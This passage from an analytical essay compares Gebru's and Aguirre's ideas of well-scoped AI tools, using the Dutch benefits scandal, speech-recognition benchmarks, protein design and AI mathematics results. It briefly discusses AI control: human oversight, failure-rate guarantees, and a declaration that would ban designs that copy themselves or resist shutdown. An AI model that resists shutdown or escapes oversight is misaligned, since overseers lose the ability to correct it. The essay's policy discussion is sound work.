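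Many of the principles would suit the AI-ethics critics, such as making companies liable for defective products, testing chatbots for effects on mental health before release, and letting people delete their personal data from training sets. Others are typical of the safety proposals, such as an off-switch for powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. On superintelligence, the Declaration repeats the Statement's two conditions for lifting a prohibition. Its organisers report that 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. The poll is evidence of support for a conditional ban, but it doesn't show how many voters would want a permanent one.

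Labour groups, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology institute, signed alongside safety groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI. Aguirre, Tegmark and Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI, also signed. The signatory with the clearest link to the AI-ethics critics is Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and co-founder of AI Now. As of May 2026, the list of signatories did not include AI Now, Gebru, Torres or Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the best-known critics of large language models.

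A missing signature doesn't prove that someone refused to sign, and the conditional ban may not have been the reason it is missing. Yampolskiy signed, even though Torres uses his argument to show that control is impossible. He expects nobody to meet the ban's condition, so he gives up little by accepting it.

Malo Bourgon of MIRI also signed the Declaration, which condemns replacing humanity. This seems to count against Torres's claim that MIRI's leaders would welcome the end of our species. Torres could reply that the Declaration never defines "humanity", so someone who counts posthuman descendants as human could sign it in good faith and still hope that they will one day replace us.

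## Would well-scoped tools answer both sets of objections?

The preamble of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* offers "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" as the alternative to replacing people. Gebru and Aguirre also want tools, but Gebru means a tool that does one job in one setting, while Aguirre means any AI that people reliably control, even one that can do nearly any job.

### Two meanings of "tool"

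Gebru's idea of a well-scoped tool comes from ordinary engineering. In the AI Now Institute interview, she said that someone interested in radiology should collect suitable data and decide what specific task the model is for, instead of claiming to build a superhuman doctor. A program that estimates how likely a scan is to show a tumour is a tool in this sense, but one that answers any medical question isn't, even if a doctor checks every answer.

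Aguirre's meaning is much wider. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the chapter of his essay about what to build instead of AGI, begins with systems that are strong in only one property, such as a bot that bids in auctions. It then adds more ambitious kinds of Tool AI:

- **Passive oracles** know a great deal about many subjects but only answer questions.
- **Human-level general systems** can do many kinds of work, though not better than skilled people.
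- **Hybrids** get perhaps half of their training computation for general ability and half for a few specialities. They would be superhuman at the specialities and nearly human at the rest.
- **Composite systems** combine several limited AI components with ordinary software, in ways that people can monitor. Only the whole would be "both highly general and highly capable".

Aguirre doesn't claim that such tools are safe. He compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, since a chainsaw can cut off a leg but has no plans of its own.

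His wording has since moved towards Gebru's. According to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he now argues for "purpose-built AI tools" with limits on access and guardrails outside the model. "Purpose-built" doesn't specify how narrow the purpose has to be, so a company could apply the term to a general office assistant.

### People decide, and a number covers the rest

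Aguirre sets two conditions for control. People must be closely involved in what a system does and make the key decisions themselves. To the extent that the system acts on its own, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do.

Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that probability. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already do this when they calculate the average time between failures and publish the evidence. For AI, the evidence might be a long record of tests or, as Aguirre hopes, a mathematical proof.

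A failure rate means little without knowing how many actions the agents take and what happens when one fails. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent and each takes 1,000 actions a day, a rate of one failure in a million actions means about ten failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a failure misfiles an email or empties a bank account.

The condition about decisions is vaguer because people can disagree about which ones are key. In March 2025, *Keep the Future Human* described close human involvement as normal for most AI systems, but this is less true now that people leave agents to work for hours. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* is more specific and calls for people to have both the authority and the capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override what a system does. The capacity is harder to ensure than the authority, which can easily be written into a job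 description, because it depends on what the person can see.

### Which of Aguirre's tools pass Gebru's test?

The auction bot passes Gebru's test because it has a defined task. The oracle and the human-level general system fail, and would still fail if they met Aguirre's two conditions. His guarantee limits what a system does on its own, but Gebru's test also covers wrong answers, which nobody can count without knowing what people will ask. The hybrid also fails because half of it is a general model.

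Composite systems are harder to judge. Suppose a hospital connects a program that transcribes what doctors say to one that translates the notes for patients. If each makes an error in one document in 100, about 2% of patients will get a faulty translation, provided the translator works as well on transcripts as it did on the texts in its own tests. The hospital can check that by testing the two programs together. This composite has a defined task and counts as well-scoped.

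Now suppose the hospital has 20 such components and lets its staff connect them however they like. There are 6,840 ways to put three different components in a row. Running 3,000 tests on each would take more than 20 million tests, and someone would still have to say what each chain was for. The combined system therefore fails Gebru's test, even though each component passes. It still does better than a single large model, because engineers can specify and test each component, as they do with the parts of a computer.

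Gebru has proposed something similar herself. In the AI Now Institute interview, she suggested that small organisations such as Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP could share data and offer a single interface, so that a customer who needed both Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages would not have to deal with each organisation separately. In Aguirre's terms this would be a composite system, though a fairly narrow one, since all of it would do language work.

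Gebru, however, wants this so that small organisations can compete with large companies while each keeps its knowledge of local languages and politics, a reason that has little to do with control. For the same reason, DAIR is building its own computing cluster so that it and its peers needn't rent from Amazon or Google. DAIR estimates that a single payment of $400,000 would replace almost $2 million a year in rental costs. If Google bought Lesan, Ghana NLP and the rest and ran their software behind one interface, the result would fit Aguirre's description of a composite system equally well, but it would defeat Gebru's purpose.

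### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The two meanings therefore overlap most in well-scoped tools. But a defined task doesn't prevent serious harm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authorities adopted in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain errors. One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and it gave higher scores to applicants who weren't Dutch.

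When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. Officials could label a parent a fraudster over a missing signature on a childcare contract and demand large sums back at once. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some parents went into debt, lost their homes or divorced. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of people. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

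The government is still paying for it. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to questions from the Dutch House of Representatives, gives these figures:

| Redress for the scandal | Figure |
|---|---|
| Victims recognised by the end of 2025 | 43,753 |
| Average payment after a full assessment | About €40,400 |
| Main compensation paid by the end of 2025 | Just over €1.7 billion |
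| Total cost by the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion |
| Total budget | €11.3 billion |

These figures cover the whole scandal, and the model was only one part of it. Amnesty International also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who ignored warnings. The tax authorities had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself. This gave them a reason to seize money whether or not the accusations were true, which no test of the model would have revealed.

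A defender of well-scoped tools could reply that this one was badly scoped. The model was self-learning, so the way it scored people could change without a programmer changing it, and a test in January might be a poor guide to its behaviour in June. It also predicted errors, but officials treated the people it selected as suspected fraudsters. A proper statement of its conditions of use would have ruled out that treatment.

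That reply is correct but doesn't address the question about citizenship. Suppose applicants without Dutch nationality did make more mistakes on the forms. Including nationality would then have improved the model's accuracy, and an engineer who cared only about accuracy would have kept it. Amnesty regards using it as racial profiling and wants a complete ban on nationality and ethnicity data in this kind of scoring.

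Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 100,000 parents apply and 2,000 of the applications contain serious errors. A model flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It has then flagged 1,800 applications with serious errors and 9,800 without, so about 84% of the flagged parents have done nothing seriously wrong. With the same failure rates, the system may be good if a flag leads to a helpful phone call, but it is terrible if a flag leads officials to stop the family's income.

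Human involvement didn't protect the parents either. The civil servants who used the scores had authority over the cases, but they couldn't see what information had produced a score, so they couldn't judge whether it made sense. Aguirre's tiers would also have placed few requirements on the model, because it was narrow and made no decisions by itself.

Governments continue to use similar tools. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty's warning that fraud-detection algorithms expose Danish welfare recipients to excessive monitoring and discrimination. In the Netherlands itself, a commission called in May for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

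### How people make narrow tools, and what they do with them

Some of the ethics critics' complaints concern how companies make AI. Gebru blames the race to build a "machine god" for stolen data, environmental damage and exploited workers. Narrower tools would help most with the environment, since small models need less electricity. They would help less with stolen data and exploited workers, because a company could still train an excellent tumour detector on scans that patients never agreed to share, and underpay the people who labelled them.

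Keep the Future Human proposes that companies pay royalties to the people whose work they train on, an idea known as "data dignity". This would partly meet the complaint, but paying people is not the same as getting their consent. Te Hiku Media's objection to licensing its Māori-language data wasn't about the price, so a rule that only required fair payment wouldn't have met it.

Gebru objects to even perfect face recognition, which implies that the harm of surveillance lies in how the tool is used. Narrowing the task further, say to finding people who attended a particular protest, could make the tool more harmful.

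Aguirre shares more of these worries than his focus on losing control might suggest. He expects Tool AI to bring scams and impersonation, deliberately addictive content, and heavy job losses over a period of years. He also warns against automating decisions where a machine might violate moral or legal principles, such as those made in court or about life and death. His answers are mostly laws about those particular harms, plus some form of universal basic income or assets. He answers "a clear…maybe" to the question of whether society can manage such tools. His hopeful conclusion also covers only tools about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025, which developers have long since surpassed.

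### When a tool is dangerous because it works

Safety researchers have their own reasons to distrust some narrow tools. For example, the narrow, passive virology system that Aguirre would move to a higher tier might help someone who wants to cause a disease as well as a scientist trying to understand one.

Testing can't remove this danger, because a more reliable virology system would also be more useful to someone who wanted to misuse it. Aguirre's liability rules don't address the problem. A developer can escape strict liability with an approved case that its system is narrow or passive, and the virology system is both.

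The issue here is who can use the system. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing dangerous models to the public, and wants regulators to assume that even private models will spread unless they are very well secured.

This can mostly be reconciled with Amnesty's demand for as much transparency as possible about the algorithms that governments use. A government can disclose that it runs a virology system, name the agency responsible and publish audit results without letting anyone download the model. Parents accused of fraud needed to know why a model had selected them, but they didn't need a copy of it.

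Narrow tools that act as agents also carry some risk of loss of control. Limiting an agent's abilities and actions to its own field reduces that risk, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this can't eliminate it. One way to make a narrow agent is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger, general one. Testers would then have to check whether the agent had also acquired unwanted abilities.

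### Conditions that would satisfy both sides

A tool that answered both sets of objections would have to meet at least five conditions, and scope by itself secures only one of them:

| Condition | What it would take | Does it come with a narrow scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Defined task | Stated inputs, outputs and conditions of use, with new tests whenever the tool changes | Yes |
| Tested failure rates | Measured errors for each group of people the tool affects, judged by what an error costs them | Partly: scope makes the tests possible, but somebody has to run them |
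| Limited autonomy | People who take the key decisions and can see enough to refuse, plus a numerical guarantee for anything the tool does alone | No: a narrow weapon can choose its own targets |
| Accountable owner | An organisation that answers for errors, training data, working conditions and access | No |
| Acceptable purpose | A use that would be justified even if the tool worked perfectly | No |

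A well-scoped tool can be tested, but people may adopt it before anyone has tested it independently. The White House's *Safe and Effective Systems* describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study later found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed and that its false alarms were making staff less attentive. Predicting sepsis is a well-defined task, so the hospitals could have asked for such a study before they bought the model.

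The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* already has wording on accountability that both sides could use. It would stop companies from using AI as a shield against legal responsibility, and after any harm it should be possible to find out why it happened and who was responsible. Dutch parents could find out neither, and accountability has come slowly since. People who are harmed need a decision without waiting years for it, as well as an owner who can pay. By the end of 2025, judges had set the agency that handles the parents' compensation 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them, according to the Tweede Kamer document.

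People will disagree most about the condition of acceptable purpose, because no measurement can settle it. Checking government benefit applications for mistakes and helping virologists are both reasonable purposes. The trouble in the first case came from treating parents as suspects, and in the second it would come from a user with other intentions. A licence would therefore have to name the permitted uses and users as well as the task, and an owner who broke those terms would have to lose it.

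The pharmacy's prescription assistant could meet most of the conditions. Its task is clear, a pharmacist can approve every order, the pharmacy can measure its errors, and few people object to repeat prescriptions. That would probably satisfy Aguirre, as long as the model's developer kept control of the model. The ethics critics would ask where the underlying model's training data came from and who had filtered its outputs, and the pharmacy couldn't tell them. To satisfy both sides, the pharmacy would need a smaller model, trained for this job by someone who could name the sources of its data.

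## Do narrow tools perform well enough to take the place of general models?

A smaller model would suit the pharmacy only if it handled prescription requests about as well as a general one. Both camps expect narrower AI to do well enough. Aguirre writes on Keep the Future Human that if people give up AGI, "we may lose surprisingly little". Gebru told the AI Now Institute that building one giant model for everything leaves many people around the world with "subpar tools".

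Gebru's claim is easier to test because it concerns products that exist, but her alternative would mean giving up more. She would do without general models altogether, while Aguirre would keep general systems up to about human level and lose only what AGI could add.

### Speech recognition in African languages

The best recent comparisons are in speech recognition, and they mostly support Gebru. They use word error rate (WER), calculated like this:

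WER = (wrong + missing + inserted) / words spoken.

If someone says ten words and the system writes 12 different ones, ten are wrong and two are extra, so the rate is 120%.

Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, tested several systems on unscripted speech in African languages, taken from podcasts, interviews and existing collections. These are the averages over 14 languages:

| System | What it is | Word error rate | Languages in which it did best |
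|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara-v2 | Speech recognition tuned for African languages | 23.8% | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google's general model for text, images and sound | 32.1% | 3 |
| Omnilingual CTC 7B | Speech recognition for a very wide range of languages | 32.2% | 2 |

On recordings about health, Sahara-v2 got 16% of the words wrong and Gemini got 30% wrong. The comparison is rough because Gemini also assigned the topic labels, and people who checked a sample found only 42% of them correct.

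All three researchers work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. They ran every system under the same conditions, but to find faulty recordings, they listened to the ones their best-performing model transcribed unusually badly. They then removed about a tenth of the samples from two of the collections. If that model was Sahara-v2, they rechecked its worst failures but not Gemini's. An independent rerun would be useful.

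Specialized models also did better in other tests. *WaxalNet* (2026) covers spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. Among the systems that handled all 19 without extra training, the best was a 7-billion-parameter version of Omnilingual, with an error rate of 52.3%. A 300-million-parameter model reached 36.2% after training on recordings in those languages. In Bambara, which millions of people speak in Mali, every version of Whisper had an error rate above 100%, according to *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026). Models from two local groups, Djelia and RobotsMali, did far better than any model from the large multilingual projects.

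Data in the right language made the difference, and a large company could also collect it if it chose to. Neither study shows that small models are better because they are small. Omnilingual also improved with extra training, to 31.5%, and beat the small model. *WaxalNet* found that a single model for all 19 languages had an error rate only 0.6 to 1.0 points higher, on average, than a separate model for each. Djelia and RobotsMali also built on existing speech models, Whisper and Parakeet, the second of which comes from the chipmaker Nvidia.

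*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and Awobade, 2025) tested models on English with African accents and found that general multimodal models coped better with varied accents but had trouble with specialist names. Models tuned on African English were competitive and responded faster.

Gebru is right that large general systems serve speakers of many African languages badly. Sahara-v2, a narrow tool, does better in this case, but it still gets almost one word in four wrong, which is too many to rely on it for a medical record without checking.

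### Te Hiku Media, Lesan and Ghana NLP

Gebru's examples are three small organisations that collect their data from the people who speak a language. Te Hiku Media, in New Zealand, has worked since 1990 to put Māori voices on the radio, according to an Ethan Zuckerman essay excerpted in Tanglao's *Te Hiku, Apertus and other smaller models for preserving small languages* (2025). Its leaders, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, bought their own hardware to train language models and kept control of the recordings, according to tesserato's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Gebru says that people are excited to contribute because they want the language to survive. By her account, when an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku replied that "you guys" had beaten the language out of their grandparents and now wanted to sell it back.

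Lesan builds translation tools for Amharic and for Tigrinya, which has about seven million native speakers. It pays people in the Tigrayan community for their knowledge of dialects and has gathered everyday speech that was not available online. Ghana NLP trained its app, Khaya, partly on Bible translations and partly on material from volunteers. Prospect describes Wikipedia editors in Tamale, in northern Ghana, who recorded hours of speech in Dagbani.

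The MacArthur Foundation's *Building a more equitable AI design for underrepresented languages* reports that Lesan outperforms Google Translate and Microsoft Translator in both of Lesan's languages, but gives no scores and doesn't name the test. The foundation has given DAIR, Gebru's institute, $2.25 million since 2023. In Tech Labari's *Paul Azunre Is Building AI for Ghanaian Languages*, Azunre, of Ghana NLP, claims wider coverage than the big companies and "significantly better performance" most of the time. These claims may well be true, but they come from a funder and a founder, and neither *AfriVox-v2* nor *WaxalNet* tested Lesan or Khaya.

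The closest independent clue comes from other systems' results in the same languages. In Akan, a Ghanaian language that includes Twi, the specialized model Sahara-v2 had an error rate of 31%, compared with 46% for Gemini, a general model. In Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, both were at about 25%, with Gemini slightly ahead. A specialized model seems to offer more for Akan than for Amharic, at least for speech, though translation could be different.

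Gebru's proposal to federate such groups behind a single interface has become the Huniki Federation. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* lists Khaya AI, Lesan AI, Algorine, Ghana NLP, Lelapa and DAIR itself as participants, but not Te Hiku. Gebru says the small groups joined partly because customers had been telling them to come back when they covered more languages.

*WaxalNet* partly supports this design. If pooling 19 languages lowers accuracy by at most a point, members could share a model as well as an interface. But the study also found that training on other languages doesn't replace training on the language itself, so the federation would still have to do the slow work of recording languages like Dagbani and Tigrinya.

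The federation will run on its own small data centre, which looks cheaper than renting. DAIR's cluster would cost $400,000 once, against almost $2 million a year for cloud services, so it would pay for itself in about ten weeks. This comparison leaves out electricity, repairs and staff, and it assumes that the cluster is busy, since a customer can stop renting computers when there is nothing to run. If the extra costs came to $300,000 a year, DAIR would spend $1.3 million over three years instead of nearly $6 million, and owning would still be cheaper as long as the cluster was in use more than about 22% of the time. Sharing it among several organisations makes that level of use easier to reach. Te Hiku had already built its own cluster on a small budget, and Gebru told Scientific American that DAIR has tried to adopt some of its practices.

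### Protein design

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, even though protein science ought to be a good field for narrow tools. The field's data are specialised, and its best-known success, AlphaFold, does a single job.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and many drugs work by attaching to one. To make a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, researchers design a suitable shape, find a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it, and pick the most promising candidates to test in the laboratory. In OpenAI's first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the sequences and helped choose the candidates. Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 attached to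 their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

Most of the other comparisons come from computer tests, which oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) also lists:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein that attaches to a target (laboratory) | 10.9%, with specialised help | RFdiffusion: 19% |
| Building a protein around a given fragment (computer) | 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
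| Designing a protein with a given overall fold (computer) | 18.9% | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches (computer) | 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |

The laboratory figures matter most, and they favour the specialist. At the reported success rates, a laboratory would have to test about 92 of GPT-6.2's designs or 53 of RFdiffusion's to get ten working proteins. OpenAI replies that the rate depends on how strictly people screen the candidates and what they count as attaching. This is a fair point, because RFdiffusion's 19% comes from its original 2023 paper, which used at least one of the targets in OpenAI's test but not all of them. Of GPT-6.2's 35 successes, 18 were on a single target and only one was on the hardest, so a different choice of targets could have changed the average a lot.

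The 43.7% result came from an internal OpenAI model. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion on that task. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised material may have affected some of the computer tests, and that its models are still weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is what AlphaFold does.

GPT-6.2 did much better in a second experiment. It wrote 182 new sequences for the parts of six small antibody fragments that bind to their target, and 128 of the redesigned fragments, or 70%, still bound to it. This is probably an easier problem, since the designer starts from a protein that already works.

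Even so, these are striking results for a general-purpose model. The specialised models took years to build, and it is now close to them on some tasks and ahead on others. But *RFD4-Proteina*, from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA, presents a newer specialised model that handles sugars, DNA and RNA as well as proteins, so OpenAI's comparison with the original RFdiffusion doesn't show how its models would do against current specialised models.

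Putting a general model inside a more specialised procedure can also help. *Generalists vs. Specialists* tested language models on artificial problems that resemble the design of biological sequences. The models did poorly when researchers simply asked them for a solution, but matched or beat a specialised solver when used as part of a search algorithm. Training a general model further for one field sometimes adds little. According to figures that prg-sh collected, OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while the general GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%.

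### Mathematics

The strongest evidence for general models is in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that month that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's general model. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that GPT-6.2 had generated the main ideas. Models from the same family were also designing proteins.

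No narrow system had achieved either result. This doesn't prove that a system trained only on mathematics couldn't have, but the burden of proof is now on people who think one could have.

The work on the Riemann hypothesis still depended on a narrow tool. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody had to know Claude's error rate, because the checker would have caught any mistake. This weakens Gebru and Torres's objection to untestable models wherever people can test each output instead. Protein design is similar, since laboratory tests show which designs bind. But someone who gets a letter in Tigrinya and can't read the language can't check the translation, and has to rely on earlier tests of the system.

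### Where breadth helps and where it doesn't

A broad model can use what it learned in one field to solve a problem in another. OpenAI thinks its models did this when designing proteins, because their written reasoning drew on "math, physics, chemistry, and biological knowledge" (quoted in らぼまる, *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表*, 2026). Users could also describe the protein they wanted in ordinary language, such as how many helices it should have or which amino acid should be buried, whereas a specialised design model usually needs its instructions in a fixed format.

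Knowledge of one case doesn't always help with another. The same laws of physics apply to every protein, but knowing Yoruba doesn't tell anyone the Bambara word for "fever". The Bambara study found no sign that training on a huge number of languages makes up for not training on the one needed.

A general model also spreads the cost of training across many uses. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and a narrow tool costs $500,000. The general model becomes cheaper for society once it replaces more than 2,000 tools, and after that each new use needs hardly any extra training. A company with many products therefore has a good reason to prefer one model. The saving matters less to an organisation that needs a single tool and wants to run it millions of times on a cheap computer. *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* (Tanner and Kerry, 2025) recommends small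 models to Indigenous communities largely because these models need less computing power and data.

Narrow models therefore have the advantage when useful data are scarce or private, when running costs matter, and when inputs hardly vary. Medical imaging seems to meet all of these conditions. Hospitals hold the scans, the machines produce them in standard formats, and a program that looks for one kind of tumour can be small. Gebru gives it as an example of a sensible use of computer vision but reports no scores, and the sepsis model that disappointed its hospitals was also narrow. A fair test would run a specialised detector and a general model on the same scans, from a hospital whose data neither was trained on. It would report missed tumours and false alarms separately, because a system could avoid missing any tumours by flagging every patient.

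### Enough for most needs, or nothing lost?

The evidence that narrow tools are enough for most needs is much better than the evidence that nothing valuable is lost without general models. Most organisations need a limited number of tasks done repeatedly, such as transcribing consultations, translating letters or checking prescriptions. For speakers of Akan or Bambara, a specialised tool may already be better than what the large companies offer.

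The second claim is hard to defend after 2026. A rule that allowed only well-scoped tools would have excluded the models behind the new mathematics, and Gebru's question about why anyone needs chatbots doesn't address that loss. The models that succeeded had learned much more than how to prove theorems, even if "prove this theorem" could be called a defined task.

Aguirre's position is less exposed to this objection because he would allow powerful general systems under supervision. His limits could still have hindered one reported result. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though another mathematician disputes the credit. A team that large could reach Aguirre's cap on the computing power used to run a system, especially since agents usually work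 faster than people.

Much of his case is that existing systems have many unexplored uses, and that medicine can advance quickly if researchers get powerful tools: "We don't need a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He accepts that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that people can wait until AGI is safe and "almost everyone" will still benefit.

Delaying a proof usually does little harm, since it would be worth nearly as much in 20 years, but people die while waiting for a cure. If a disease kills 200,000 people a year and relying on narrower tools delays the cure by five years, a million more people die. Waiting would still save more lives on average if building AGI sooner raised the chance of killing all eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. If cures for ten such diseases were delayed, that threshold would rise to 1 in 800. Aguirre thinks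 the danger is far greater than either figure, but someone who thinks it is smaller could accept everything he says about tools and still want to build AGI sooner.
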